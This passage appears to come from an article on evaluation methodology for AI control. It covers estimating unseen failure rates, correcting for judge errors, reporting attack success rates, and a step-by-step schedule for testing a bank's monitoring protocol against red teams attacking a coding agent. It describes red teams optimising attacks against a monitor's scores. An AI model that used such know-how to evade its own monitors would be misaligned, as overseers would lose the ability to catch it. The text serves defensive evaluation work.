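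A human red team can produce the same error by repeating itself. If the team in the example uses its favourite attack 60 more times and succeeds each time, the estimate falls from 6/40 to 6/100, even though the team has tried no new attacks. Pooling results from several rounds causes another problem, because each repair changes which attacks can succeed.

Böhme's *STADS* (2018), which introduced this approach to software testing, reports that the bias shrinks as a fuzzer's discoveries slow down. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests measuring the bias during the search by comparing predictions with what testers find next. An estimate of 15% implies at most about three new kinds in the next 20 successes. If the red team finds eight, the organiser should distrust the estimate and keep going.

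Even with random sampling, the organiser can't recalculate an ordinary Good–Turing limit every day and stop the first time it looks low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that allows this. It keeps a betting score like the one above, which grows when a session shows no new kind of failure and shrinks when it does. The method works because the chance of seeing something new can only fall as the list of known failures grows.

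In a test on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, the chance of seeing a new kind of failure started at around 15%. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that this chance had dropped below 10%. That many sessions is manageable for automated tests of ordinary use but not for human red-teamers.

The guarantee also requires the sessions to follow the pattern of real use or differ from it in a known way, and nobody can ensure that for a hostile model's attacks. The method ignores how much harm a failure does, so one very rare catastrophe barely affects the result. A low estimate is therefore a poor reason to deploy, though it is a fair reason to end development and move on to a final test.

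### What to publish with the score

Readers will want to compare the final score with scores from other evaluations. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing and each measures it accurately.

The earlier comparison of 392 tries with one fails the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same fault in a large study that gave elaborate attacks about 50 tries per request but unaltered requests only one. When they gave the unaltered requests 50 tries at a setting that makes a model's answers more random, 83% succeeded against one model. The best elaborate attack had reportedly reached 88%, although a different judge scored it. An organiser should therefore report how a simple attack does with the same number of tries.

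Test cases may also fail to represent the intended harm. In the same study, ten requests were supposed to violate a company's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them. In a control evaluation, someone should check that completing each side task would cause the harm the organiser named.

Errors by the judge matter most when successes are rare. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

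(share of real successes the judge detects) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α).

Suppose the judge detects 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. A protocol with a true success rate of 4% will appear to have a rate of 8.4%, and one with a true rate of 2% will appear to have a rate of 6.7%. The second protocol's true rate is half the first's, but its measured rate is only about a fifth lower. Missed successes also weaken the evidence from a run in which the judge finds no successes. If the judge misses one success in ten, 299 trials with none detected rule out a rate of 1.1% instead of 1%. The organiser should measure the judge's errors separately for each protocol.

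With each rate, the organiser should publish:

- the harm, the exact test for success, and how the organiser chose the scenarios
- the red team's access, instructions, time and budget
- what counts as one trial, with the number of independent trials and successes as whole numbers
- whether a success means one attempt or the best of several
- the judge's error rates for this protocol
- how often the red team beat protocols with planted weaknesses
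- the stopping rule and the results of all earlier final tests
- the usefulness score

AI developers rarely publish exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave both. Organisers should log every attempt, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often couldn't correct a flawed comparison afterwards without detailed records.

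### A complete schedule

The schedule below is for the bank that wants an AI agent to maintain its payment software. The bank would shut the agent down after catching it once and wants to rule out a success rate of 1% or more per attempt. An independent green team acts as organiser and publishes the schedule before play begins.

1. **Preparation.** The green team defines a successful attack, sets both teams' access and budgets, and requires the agent to do at least 85% as much honest work as it would without safeguards. It tests the red teams on ten copies of a simple protocol with planted weaknesses. Any team that finds fewer than seven gets more training or new members.
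2. **Development.** The teams play up to six rounds. In each, the blue team has two weeks to revise its protocol and freeze it, and the regular red team then has two weeks to attack. The green team reruns all old attacks and gives the blue team the logs. The blue team may end this stage early, because none of these scores counts towards the result.
3. **Final freeze.** The blue team submits one version. The green team measures its usefulness and runs the sealed attacks, reporting only pass or fail. After a failure, the blue team may revise the protocol and resubmit it once.
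4. **Red's last move.** A held-out red team reads the frozen protocol and receives the sealed attacks. It has three weeks and 2,000 practice attempts with the monitor's scores, and it uses the whole budget even if it finds a good attack on the first day. It then names its strongest attack, judged on practice runs alone.
5. **Scoring.** The green team runs this attack once in each of 368 fresh scenarios, drawn at random from a large pool. It completes all 368 even if an early attack succeeds, because the bank needs to know the rate. The protocol passes if every attack fails.
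6. **Second chance.** If the protocol fails, the blue team studies the logs and repairs it. A new held-out team then repeats steps 4 and 5 with new scenarios. A second failure ends the evaluation, and the bank doesn't deploy the agent.
7. **Reported score.** The headline is the number of successful attacks out of 368 in the most recent final test. If it is zero, the green team reports that this attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, with 95% confidence. It lists any failed final test directly below, and gives the development and sealed-attack scores separately.
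8. **Reopening.** The result lapses if anyone changes part of the frozen protocol, if the agent gets a new model, new tools or a new kind of work, or if staff stop following the written procedures. It also lapses if someone finds a better attack, if the blue team turns out to have seen held-out material, or after twelve months. The bank then suspends the agent until a protocol passes steps 3 to 5 again, with a new held-out team.

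The final test has 368 runs instead of 299 because the blue team may take it twice. An attack with a 1% success rate has about a 2.5% chance of failing in all 368 runs, so the chance of a lucky pass across both tests is at or below 5%.

A strict test will also reject some good protocols. If the strongest attack has a true success rate of 0.1%, the protocol will fail a single final test about 31% of the time, which is one reason to allow a second test. If the bank only needed to rule out success rates of 2% or more, 183 runs per test would be enough.
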